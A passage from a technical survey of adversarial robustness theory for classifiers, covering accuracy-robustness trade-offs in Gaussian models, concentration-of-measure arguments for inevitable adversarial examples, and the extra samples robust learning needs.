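for every ε ≥ 2m. With p = 0.95, the bound is 19η. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

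The proof compares two situations. In the first, the true label is −1, there is no attack, and the strong coordinate is wrong. In the second, the true label is +1, the strong coordinate is right, and the attacker has reversed the weak ones. In both, the strong coordinate points to +1 and the weak ones to −1, and the inputs have the same distribution, so the classifier can't distinguish the two. It therefore predicts +1 at the same rate in both, although that prediction is correct only in the second.

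Let b be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong coordinate is wrong, and a its error rate on the other clean inputs, both averaged over the two labels. The classifier's standard error is pa + (1 − p)b. Its accuracy under the attack is pb + (1 − p)a, because errors on clean inputs become correct answers. Since p is at least 1/2, this accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error, which proves the bound. For p = 0.95, the strong coordinate is wrong on only 5% of clean inputs. A classifier with 1% standard error can therefore agree with the strong coordinate in at most a fifth of these cases, which is too few to resist the attack.

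The theorem does not rule out robust classification for this distribution. Predicting the sign of the strong coordinate gives standard and robust accuracy of p, or 95%, for any ε below 1. The theorem limits the robust accuracy of classifiers with high standard accuracy, and it gives no bound if p = 1, because the strong coordinate alone is then both perfectly accurate and robust.

Tsipras and colleagues also show that the training objective determines which of these classifiers a learner finds. They analyse a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, trained with unlimited data. If m is at least 4/√(d − 1) and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives a classifier that ignores the weak coordinates and has standard and robust accuracy p. The conflict is a property of the data, but the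 near-total failure under attack comes from optimising only for clean inputs.

They looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 7s. Adversarial training removed the weight from pixels only weakly correlated with the label, and the ℓ1 norm of the weights fell from about 41 to 14. Ordinary training on a few strongly correlated pixels produced an even more robust classifier than adversarial training.

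### Data without erasable weak features

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that this construction needs overlapping classes and an attacker strong enough to reverse the weak features. They prove that if every possible input of one class is at least 2r from every possible input of the other, some classifier has perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius r. This classifier assigns each point to the nearest class. An attacker who moves an input by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from the other, so the classification doesn't change. With this separation, the two kinds of accuracy don't conflict up to radius r, and any loss of accuracy has to come from limited data or the training method.

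Yang and colleagues report that several image datasets are separated in this way, and conclude that the conflict seen in neural networks is not intrinsic. But a finite sample can look well separated even when the underlying distribution has a severe conflict. In the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, even the closest of a billion independent pairs from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞ distance. An attacker can make two inputs identical only if they are within 2ε = 0.2 of each other, a distance 20 times smaller. Yet no classifier in that example has a robust error below 2.9%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible inputs, whereas they measured only the images in the datasets.

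The objection also applies more to severe conflicts than to mild ones. At ε = 0.02 and 0.04 in the table, the attacker can't erase any coordinate, but the best weights have already changed. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that for equally likely Gaussian classes, the most robust classifier loses standard accuracy at most in proportion to ε² when ε is small. They suggest this loss could be negligible in many applications. However, how small ε must be depends on the weak coordinates. In the worked example, their bound applies only up to a radius of about 0.029, and most of the loss occurs at larger radii.

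Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove a related result for very flexible classifiers and any norm. They show that the robust decision boundary lies within a distance of order ε of the standard Bayes classifier's boundary if the Bayes boundary is regular enough, and within order √ε otherwise. A small distance doesn't by itself mean a small difference in error, which also depends on how much data lies between the boundaries.

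### Unequal class sizes

When the classes overlap, a conflict can arise even with a single coordinate and no weak features. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) study Gaussian classes with unequal probabilities and an ℓ2 attacker. They first prove that a linear classifier is still optimal. Among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by ε in every direction, so one can replace any classifier's decision regions with half-spaces without increasing its standard or robust error.

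With round noise, the only remaining choice is where to put the threshold along μ. Let σ = 1, let the class means lie at ±‖μ‖₂ on that line, and let π be the probability of class +1. The best threshold is

ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(‖μ‖₂ − ε))

If the two classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the threshold stays at the midpoint for every ε. Otherwise, a larger ε moves the threshold further towards the rarer class, because the attacker effectively brings the class means closer together. An input then gives less evidence about its label, so the classifier has to rely more on which class is more common.

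Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. A threshold of 0.69 minimizes standard error at 11.2%, but its robust error is 20.8%, slightly worse than the 20% from always answering −1. A threshold of 1.39 minimizes robust error at 18.6%, but raises standard error to 13.7%. Thresholds between these two values give all the best trade-offs between the two errors, and no classifier of any kind improves on them.

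The change raises standard error only for the rarer class, from 38% to 65%. For the common class, standard error falls from 4.5% to 0.9%. This difference is hard to see in the overall figures because the rare class makes up only a fifth of the data.

Imbalance normally makes classification easier, since a classifier can gain accuracy by favouring the more common class. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues find that a slight imbalance can instead raise the standard error of the most robust classifier. With means of ±1 and ε = 0.6, changing the split from 50:50 to 40:60 lowers the best standard error from 15.9% to 15.4%, but raises the most robust classifier's from 15.9% to 16.4%.

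### A third class in the middle

With three classes, a robust classifier may have to ignore one of them. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussians on a line, with probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Let their means be −1, 0 and 1, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.4. The classifier with the lowest standard error assigns inputs between −0.35 and 0.35 to the middle class. This interval is narrower than 2ε, so an attacker can push any input out of it, and the middle class has a robust error of 100%. The interval also makes the outer classes easier to attack, since the attacker can push their inputs into it.

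If the classifier never predicts the middle class and puts a single threshold at zero, its robust error falls from 58.0% to 49.2%, while its standard error rises only from 39.8% to 41.1%. Dobriban and colleagues prove that this is the best choice among classifiers that assign each class a single, possibly empty, interval of the line.

They also find that the best thresholds can jump when the class probabilities change slightly. An interval for the middle class is useful only if it is wider than 2ε, so it can't grow gradually from nothing. If the outer classes stay equally likely in the example above, the most robust classifier ignores the middle class until its probability reaches about 42%. At that point, the best interval jumps from empty to about [−2.3, 2.3], and under attack the classifier gets most inputs from the outer classes wrong instead. The lowest robust error is about 58% on both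 sides of the jump. Without an attacker, the thresholds change continuously.

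## Impossibility arguments from high-dimensional geometry

The results so far require a formula for the two class distributions. In 2018, several groups looked for limits under weaker assumptions. They argued that in high dimensions almost every input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong, however it was trained. Their arguments all use concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional distributions to place almost all their mass close to any set that is not very small. But the arguments rely on different assumptions about the data and different definitions of an adversarial example, so some don't apply to two Gaussian classes or to photographs.

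### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Suppose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance σ²I, and a classifier's error set, the inputs it gets wrong, has probability p. Then the inputs within ℓ2 distance r of the error set have a total probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, so Φ(t) = 1 − Q(t), and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

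The bound is exact for a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. If the boundary lies aσ from the centre of the Gaussian, the half-space has probability Φ(−a). Adding every point within distance r of it moves the boundary r closer to the centre, so the probability rises to Φ(−a + r/σ). *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that no other set of the same probability expands less. A classifier's adversarial error therefore can't fall below the bound, even if its errors are confined to a ball or scattered in small pockets.

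If the error rate p is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of an error and at least 99% lie within 4.65σ. A typical noise vector in 10,000 dimensions has length 100σ, so for at least half the inputs an attacker needs a perturbation at most 2.3% as long as the noise. This percentage shrinks as the dimension d grows, because the typical noise length grows as σ√d while the bound on the distance to an error does not depend on d. A random perturbation of the same length would almost never work, since its component along any fixed direction is typically about 0.023σ.

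An ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε can reach every point within ℓ2 distance ε, so the same bound applies with r = ε. The bound can't be improved in general, because if the error set depends on a single coordinate, an ℓ∞ attacker can move that coordinate no further than an ℓ2 attacker with the same radius. It therefore guarantees much less error under ℓ∞ attacks, where ε is usually a small fraction of each coordinate's range.

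### Arguments that start from existing errors

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied classifiers that decide which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. They proved that if a classifier mislabels a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(p)/√d, where d is the dimension. In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate limits this distance to about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Doubling this limit would require cutting the error rate to roughly one in 600,000.

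The trained networks came close to this limit. One made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet a gradient search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere.

Their theorem uses the error-region definition, so it gives no bound for a perfect classifier. One perfect classifier for this problem checks whether the length of x exceeds 1.15, and an attacker has to move a point by 0.15 to change its answer. Gilmer and colleagues also found a perfect classifier by ordinary training, using a network with squared activations and about 50 million training points. With one million points, the same network made no errors in random tests but had adversarial examples.

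*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) claims a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest sample, so its method may need less data. Nearest-neighbour classification fails on the spheres because a point on the outer sphere is typically about 1.84 from other points on that sphere but only about 1.64 from points on the inner one.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any space in which almost all the probability lies close to every set of probability at least 1/2. The proof expands the error set twice, first until it covers half the probability and then until it covers nearly everything. For a Gaussian and a 1% error rate, each expansion takes 2.33σ. The theorem also covers inputs made of d independent components of any kind. An attacker who can replace on the order of √d of them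 can push almost every input into the error set, unless the classifier's error rate was extremely small.

Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training data. If a learning algorithm has even a small chance of producing a bad classifier, an attacker can make this outcome almost certain by replacing roughly √n of the n training examples, and the replacements can all have correct labels.

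These results again use the error-region definition and require a classifier that already makes some errors. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the same is true of Dohmatob's 2019 "no free lunch" theorem, which extends this approach to the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy.

### Arguments that include perfect classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use the prediction-change definition, so their argument doesn't require the classifier to make errors. They assume that a smooth generator turns a vector of k independent standard normal numbers, called latent variables, into an image. In the simplest version, smoothness means that moving the latent vector by t changes the image by at most Lt, for a constant L.

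If no class contains more than half of the images, the other classes together always cover at least half of the latent space. The isoperimetric inequality then applies to those other classes directly, with p ≥ 1/2 in place of a small error rate. The fraction of images whose label changes within distance ε is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(ε/L)²/2)

At ε = 2L, this is 83%. If the images are scaled to the typical length of the latent vectors, about √k, a perturbation of 2L is small relative to the images when k is large. The problem gets worse with more classes. For equally common classes and ε = L, the general form of the theorem gives at least 68% with two classes and 89% with ten.

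Fawzi and colleagues also prove that accurate classifiers share adversarial perturbations. If two classifiers disagree on at most 2% of images and no class is too large, then for at least 79% of images, a single perturbation of length at most 2L changes both classifiers' answers. This could explain why attacks designed for one network often work on another.

The theorem applies to a perfect classifier because its output also has to change somewhere in the image space. But the generator could have produced the perturbed image, and a perfect classifier labels it correctly. For such a classifier, the theorem shows that images with different true labels lie close together.

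In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the inputs are images with pixel values between 0 and 1, so they lie in a d-dimensional cube. The theorem requires a limit U on how densely a class can fill any part of the cube, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over all of it. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the probability that an image is misclassified or has an ℓ2 adversarial example within ε is at least

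1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The published theorem mistakenly has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct. The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it applies to perfect classifiers.

Suppose each of two classes is uniformly distributed over half of the 10,000-dimensional cube, so U = 2. At an ℓ2 radius of ε = 1, at least 98.6% of images are vulnerable, although two random points in the cube are about 41 apart. A related bound for ℓ0 attacks shows that changing 300 pixels is enough for 99.95% of images. For ℓ∞ attacks, the bound is no better than for ℓ2 and gives little information at realistic radii. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets in the cube do expand that slowly under ℓ∞ perturbations, so the weak bound is not a flaw in their proof.

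Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube argument to attackers who want a particular wrong label. If the classifier assigns at least a fraction V of the cube to that label, the attacker needs an extra ℓ2 radius of only about √(ln(1/V)/π). For a label that occupies a thousandth of the cube, the extra radius is about 1.5 in any dimension.

| Argument | Assumption about the data | Definition of adversarial example | Applies to a perfect classifier? |
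|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on concentric spheres | Error region | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Error region | No |
| Dohmatob | Concentrated spaces | Error region | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of Gaussian latent variables | Prediction change | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded densities on a cube | Corrupted instance | Yes |

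Later papers sometimes mix up these conditions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that adversarial examples on the concentric spheres exist even for an optimal classifier, but the perfect network that Gilmer's group trained is a counterexample. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) seems to swap the assumptions of the Fawzi and Shafahi papers in its summary of earlier work.

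*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) defines an input's "escape energy" as the size of the smallest allowed perturbation that brings it to the decision boundary. It then studies how the probability that an input's escape energy falls below the attacker's budget grows with that budget. The paper aims to provide a common language for analysing robustness, and its listed contributions include no new lower bound on robust error. The theory also assumes data on a compact surface, whereas Gaussian data extends over the whole space.

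### Why well-separated Gaussian classes escape

In the Gaussian model, one can apply the isoperimetric inequality to each class separately. The error set for a class is the region where the classifier gives the other label. The inequality holds for every classifier, but it gives a useful limit only if the error set has a noticeable probability.

In the running example, the classifier with weights along μ has an error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹, so Φ⁻¹(p) = −20. An input lies within distance r of an error with probability Φ(−20 + r/5), which reaches one half at r = 100. The bound holds with equality because the error set is a half-space, and it agrees with the lowest robust error calculated earlier for an ℓ2 attacker. A typical noise vector in this example has length 500, so the attacker needs a perturbation about a fifth as long to cause errors on half the inputs.

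How fragile the classes are in high dimension depends on how the means grow with d. If every coordinate keeps a mean of 1, then ‖μ‖₂ = √d grows as fast as the typical noise length, and the attacker always needs a perturbation of about a fifth of that length. If the distance between the means stays fixed, so does the overlap between the classes. Some errors are then unavoidable, and as d grows they lie closer to typical inputs relative to the length of the noise.

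The inequality still implies that a robust classifier needs an error rate far too low to measure by testing on clean data. In the running example, a classifier with an error rate of one in a million would probably make no mistakes on a test set of 10,000 inputs. But half of all inputs would lie within 24 of an error, compared with 100 for the best classifier. Lowering the error rate to one in a billion would increase the distance from 24 to only 30.

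The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues doesn't depend on existing errors, but the Gaussian model violates its smoothness assumption. To produce both classes from Gaussian latent variables, a generator can use the sign of one variable as the label. When this variable crosses zero, the output jumps by 2‖μ‖₂, or 200 in the running example. Fawzi and colleagues say that generators with a different function for each class can count as non-smooth. With the jump included, their theorem gives no guarantee for radii up to 200, twice the radius at which an ℓ2 attacker reduces the best classifier to chance.

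### Whether image classes are spread out enough

The cube theorem depends on U, which can be enormous for images. If every pixel in a class stays within half of its possible range, U is at least 2^d. In 10,000 dimensions, the theorem then gives no information until ε reaches about 47, more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) turned this weakness into a necessary condition for robustness, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate and test. A class is localised if a share of at least 1 − b of its probability lies in a set with volume at most Ce^(−ad), for some constant C. A classifier can have a robust error of at most b only if at least one class is localised in this way, at a rate a that depends on the attacker's radius. (Pal and colleagues call these classes "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.)

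The cube argument suggests why. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class, the points that an attacker can't move out of this region have total volume at most e^(−πε²). When ε² grows in proportion to d, this volume shrinks exponentially with d, and a robustly classified class must have almost all of its probability mass there. Localisation alone isn't enough, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated, which makes the condition sufficient.

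In their June 2026 study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation in three image collections: VegSeed (vegetable seeds, 15 classes), Food-30 (food, 30 classes) and ResynthDB (synthetic images, 10 classes, grouped by the AI generator that made them). They fitted a box around the images in each class, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/d, which is larger for a smaller box.

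As the resolution increased from 32×32 to 96×96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. For VegSeed, the typical side of the box therefore shrank from 0.45 to about 0.05, where 1 is the full range of a pixel value.

With classes this localised, the cube theorem gives no useful limit. Let γ = ε²/d be the mean squared change per pixel value. Even for λ = 0.80, the lowest of these averages, the bound stays below zero until γ reaches about 0.25. A change that large could turn any image uniformly grey. The attacks in the study typically needed a γ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

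The exact values of λ are less reliable than the overall finding. A 96×96 colour image consists of 27,648 numbers, and the researchers needed more images than that in each class to measure a volume. They produced at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals, although VegSeed has only 300 originals per class. Such a sample probably understates how widely real images vary, and the researchers describe the added images mainly as a numerical device. The box around all VegSeed classes together was also tiny, with λ = 2.31 at 96×96, which shows that the images are localised as a whole but not that the classes are far apart.

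An older comparison also suggests that the geometry of images doesn't force errors to be close to the data. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset and is 6.59 away from a digit on average. The errors of a convolutional network they trained in 2018, with a similar error rate, were only 1.3 away. MNIST varies much more in some directions than in others, so a set of errors can lie far out along a direction in which the data varies a lot.

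### Easier attacks at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks become less robust as resolution increases, although one might expect the reverse if localisation makes robustness possible. They shrank the same high-resolution images to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400, which kept the content fixed while changing d. For each collection and resolution, they trained four types of network in four ways: without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the inputs, and with denoising. This gave 192 networks, each of which worked at only one resolution.

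A gradient attack then searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed each correct answer. The table shows the mean squared change γ that was enough to make the most robust network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

| Images | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 | Reduction from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 times |
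| Food-30 | 3.15 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 times |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 22 times |

On the usual 0–255 scale, the root-mean-square change for VegSeed fell from 6.6 levels to 1.7. Forcing a particular wrong label required a γ about two to four times as large on average, and this also fell as resolution increased.

"Easier" here refers to the change per pixel. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation, √(γd), grew between 64×64 and 400×400, by a factor of 1.6 for VegSeed, 2.6 for Food-30 and 1.3 for ResynthDB, so an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget would find the larger images harder to attack. But the ℓ2 length of the images grows by a factor of about 6, so the perturbation becomes smaller relative to the image.

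Shafahi and colleagues had already shown that more pixels don't necessarily change the fundamental limit. If each pixel in every image is replaced with a b×b block of identical pixels, the ℓ2 radius needed to defeat all classifiers grows by a factor of exactly b, and γ stays the same. In their experiments on enlarged MNIST digits, ordinary networks nevertheless became more vulnerable, while adversarially trained ones followed the predicted scaling.

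Real high-resolution photographs contain extra detail, so this theorem doesn't apply to them directly, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, the data or the networks. A simple construction suggests that the networks are at least partly responsible. A classifier for 256×256 images could average each 4×4 block of pixels and pass the result to a network trained at 64×64. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a γ as at 64×64. For VegSeed, that is about nine times what the most robust 256×256 network withstood. This factor is approximate because the study shrank its images by interpolation instead of averaging, and its attack may have missed smaller perturbations. The classifier would lose some standard accuracy, since the low-resolution networks were usually less accurate on clean images.

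## Why robust learning can need about √d times more samples

The weights of the most robust classifier depend on μ, which a learner must estimate from examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that an estimate good enough for ordinary classification can be far too rough for robust classification. Against an ℓ∞ attacker with a fixed radius, robust classification in the Gaussian model can require about √d times as many examples as ordinary classification, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the algorithm. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called this the only known formal example of an information-theoretic gap between ordinary and robust classification, meaning a gap that unlimited computing power can't close.

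The comparison is interesting only if some classifier has both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy, so that the learner lacks only examples. Schmidt and colleagues therefore set ‖μ‖₂ = √d, as in the running example, and let σ grow as large as a constant times d^(1/4). For d = 10,000, d^(1/4) is 10, twice the running example's σ of 5.

### One example is enough for ordinary accuracy

The positive results use the mean classifier, whose weight vector w is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the n training examples. With a single example, w = yx. If σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), this one-example classifier has a standard error of at most 1% with high probability.

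A single example can be enough for low standard error even though it is mostly noise. In the running example, μ has length 100 and the noise has a length of about 500. But the noise in a new input is independent of the noise in the weights, so the 10,000 coordinate-wise products of the two have random signs and largely cancel when the classifier adds them up. The signal doesn't cancel and contributes about 10,000 to the score, while the score's standard deviation is σ‖w‖₂, or about 2,550. The standard error is therefore about Q(3.92), or 0.004%.

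In general, the signal grows as d and the noise in the score as σ²√d, so their ratio is roughly √d/σ². σ can therefore grow as d^(1/4) without lowering this ratio. By direct calculation, one example is enough for 1% standard error when σ is at most about 0.65 times d^(1/4), which is 6.5 in 10,000 dimensions. The published proof has a smaller constant and covers σ only up to about 0.93 for the same number of dimensions.

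A referee of the paper by Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that learning from one example is possible only because the classes are symmetric. One class has mean μ and the other −μ, so an example of either class gives an estimate of both means. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves a similar result for a more general Gaussian model, in which the learner also estimates an offset. Its method needs two labelled examples to reach 1% error.

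General-purpose learning theory would have hidden the gap. A standard bound for support vector machines says that the error shrinks like √((ρ/γ)²/n), where ρ is the length of the inputs and γ is the margin, their distance from the decision boundary. In the running example, ρ is about 510 and γ about 100, so the bound is roughly √(26/n) if one ignores constants. It exceeds 1 until n reaches 26, although a single example already gives an error of 0.004%. The ratio (ρ/γ)² grows as √d in this model, so the margin bound suggests a cost of order √d even for ordinary accuracy. (Schmidt and colleagues write d^(1/4) here, but the ratio enters the bound squared.)

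### How noisy weights help the attacker

An ℓ∞ attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁. In the running example, each learned weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 5/√n. At n = 1, the noise raises the average absolute weight from 1 to about 4.07, and about 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can lower the score by about 20,300, twice the average signal of 10,000.

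The noise in the weights does little harm on clean inputs because it mostly cancels. The attacker shifts each coordinate according to the sign of its weight, so the errors add up and the damage grows in proportion to d instead of √d.

More examples reduce the noise in the weights. The table shows the robust error of the mean classifier for each n, calculated from the formula for linear classifiers using typical values of w·μ, ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ at that n.

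| n | Average absolute weight | Attacker's effect on the score | Standard error | Robust error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | −20,300 | 0.004% | 99.998% |
| 4 | 2.15 | −10,800 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 71% |
| 9 | 1.56 | −7,800 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1.2% |
| 25 | 1.17 | −5,800 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 1.01 | −5,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁷² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| μ known | 1 | −5,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

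With four examples, the classifier would almost never mislabel clean data, yet the attacker can make it mislabel most inputs. The robust error drops sharply between n = 4 and n = 9, around the point where the attacker's effect falls below the signal of 10,000. It also depends on which examples the learner receives. About two-thirds of training sets give a robust error between 66% and 77% at n = 4, and between 0.8% and 1.7% at n = 9.

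These figures describe only the mean classifier. With one example, it does much worse than chance, so the table can't show what the best learner would achieve. The radius is below 1, the point at which an attacker defeats every classifier, but above 1/4, the limit of the simplest version of the published guarantee.

The same calculation shows where √d comes from. While noise dominates the weights, their average absolute value is about 0.8σ/√n, so the attacker can lower the score by about 0.8εσd/√n. The signal is d. The attacker's effect is smaller than the signal once

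n > 0.64 ε²σ²

In the running example, this rule of thumb gives n = 4, and the exact crossing lies between 4 and 5. If σ is proportional to d^(1/4), then σ² is proportional to √d, and the number of examples needed is of order ε²√d.

### The guarantee for the mean classifier

Schmidt and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. Let ‖μ‖₂ = √d and let σ be at most d^(1/4)/32. With high probability, the mean classifier has an ℓ∞ robust error of at most 1% if

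- n ≥ 1, for ε up to d^(−1/4)/4
- n ≥ 64ε²√d, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4

So even one training example gives some robustness against a weak enough attacker. In the running example, a classifier learned from one training example has a robust error of 1% at ε = 0.1, by direct calculation.

The proof has two parts. The average of n examples is μ plus noise with a standard deviation of σ/√n per coordinate. Standard inequalities for Gaussian vectors show that this average is unlikely to be much longer than expected, or to have a much smaller product with μ than expected. Let ŵ be the average rescaled to length 1. Then, except with a probability of at most 2·exp(−d/(8(σ² + 1))),

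ŵ·μ ≥ √d · (2√n − 1)/(2√n + 4σ)

The other part limits what the attacker can do. A vector of length 1 in d dimensions has an ℓ1 norm of at most √d, so the attacker can lower the score by at most ε√d. The robust error is therefore at most any chosen η if

ε ≤ (2√n − 1)/(2√n + 4σ) − σ√(2 ln(1/η))/√d

This inequality holds for any σ and any radius, so it applies to the running example, where σ = 5 and ε = 0.5 are both too large for the simplified theorem. It guarantees 1% robust error there once n reaches about 406, but direct calculation shows that 10 examples are enough. Most of the difference comes from a loose bound on the length of the learned weights. As n grows, the right-hand side approaches 1 minus a small correction, so the mean classifier eventually becomes robust at almost any radius below 1, the threshold in the running example.

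### A limit on every learner

To show that no learner can do without these extra examples, Schmidt and colleagues need an argument that applies to every algorithm, including those that output neural networks. If μ were fixed, an algorithm could have it built in and need no examples. They therefore choose μ at random, drawing each coordinate independently from a standard normal distribution. Its length is then very close to √d, as before. The learner may know this distribution, called the prior, but not the value of μ. The theorem concerns the robust error averaged over μ and the training examples.

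The proof looks at the problem from the learner's point of view. Instead of fixing μ and then generating examples, one can generate the examples first and ask which values of μ are plausible given them. The two orders give the same joint distribution, and hence the same average error. Let z̄ be the average of the products yᵢxᵢ. (The printed proof at one point defines z̄ as a sum, but its later steps use the average.) Given the examples, each coordinate of μ has a normal distribution with variance σ²/(σ² + n), and the vector of their means is

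μ̂ = n/(σ² + n) · z̄

This posterior mean is the learner's best estimate of μ. It is closer to zero than z̄ because much of z̄ is noise.

The learner is uncertain about both μ and the noise in a new input. Given both uncertainties, an input labelled +1 has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ̂, and an input labelled −1 has one with mean −μ̂, each with variance σ² + σ²/(σ² + n) in every coordinate. As far as the learner can tell, the new input comes from a Gaussian model whose class mean is μ̂ instead of μ.

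The attacker can then use the fixed shift from the calculation of the robust Bayes error. If no coordinate of μ̂ exceeds ε in absolute value, shifting the classes towards each other by μ̂ makes the learner's two distributions for the new input identical. Any classifier the learner outputs then has an average error of 1/2.

It remains to find how often μ̂ is small enough. Averaged over μ and the examples, z̄ has a variance of 1 + σ²/n in each coordinate. Multiplying by the shrinkage factor gives each coordinate of μ̂ a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)). For every learning algorithm,

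average robust error ≥ ½ · P[√(n/(σ² + n)) · ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε]

where v is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers and ‖v‖∞ is the largest of their absolute values.

That maximum is typically close to √(2 ln d) and rarely exceeds twice this value. Schmidt and colleagues use the larger figure to obtain a simpler statement: the average robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2 whenever

n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 ln d)

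When σ is a constant times d^(1/4), this lower bound is of order ε²√d/ln d. The mean classifier needs order ε²√d examples, so the upper and lower bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor. Schmidt and colleagues mention that no lower bound on error that holds for every learner can exceed the chance level of 1/2.

The attacker in this proof is weaker than the rules allow, because it gives up if any coordinate of μ̂ is too large for the shift to be legal. Bhagoji and colleagues later removed the logarithmic gap by including cases where the shifted classes are hard but not impossible to tell apart. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) also gives matching upper and lower bounds for this model.

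### The size of the gap in particular dimensions

The lower bound is too weak to be useful in the running example. At n = 1 and ε = 0.5, the shift is allowed only if all 10,000 normal numbers stay within 2.55 of zero. About 1% of them will fall outside that range, so the probability that they all stay within it is practically zero, and the theorem guarantees only a robust error of at least about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The simplified condition doesn't help, since it requires n to be at most 0.085. The mean classifier does have high robust error for small n, but this theorem doesn't show that other learners would too.

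The bound becomes useful in much higher dimensions. Take d = 10⁸ and σ = 50, which keeps σ at half of d^(1/4). One example still gives the mean classifier a standard error of about 0.003%. At ε = 0.5, the lower bound on every learner's average robust error changes with n as follows:

| n | Robust error of any learner is at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 16 | 48% |
| 18 | 36% |
| 19 | 21% |
| 20 | 7% |
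| 21 | 0.7% |

Therefore, no algorithm can do much better than guessing with up to about 18 examples, and none can reach 1% error with fewer than 21. The simplified condition applies only up to n = 4, because it allows for a maximum twice as large as the typical one.

The next table repeats the calculation for three values of d, with ε = 0.5 and σ = d^(1/4)/2 throughout. The third column gives the number of examples the mean classifier needs for 1% standard error. The last two columns give the lower bound on the number of examples needed for 1% robust error and the number that is enough for the mean classifier to reach it.

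| d | σ | Standard, mean classifier | Robust, any learner | Robust, mean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 5 | 1 | no information | 10 |
| 10⁸ | 50 | 1 | at least 21 | about 510 |
| 10¹² | 500 | 1 | at least about 1,300 | about 48,000 |

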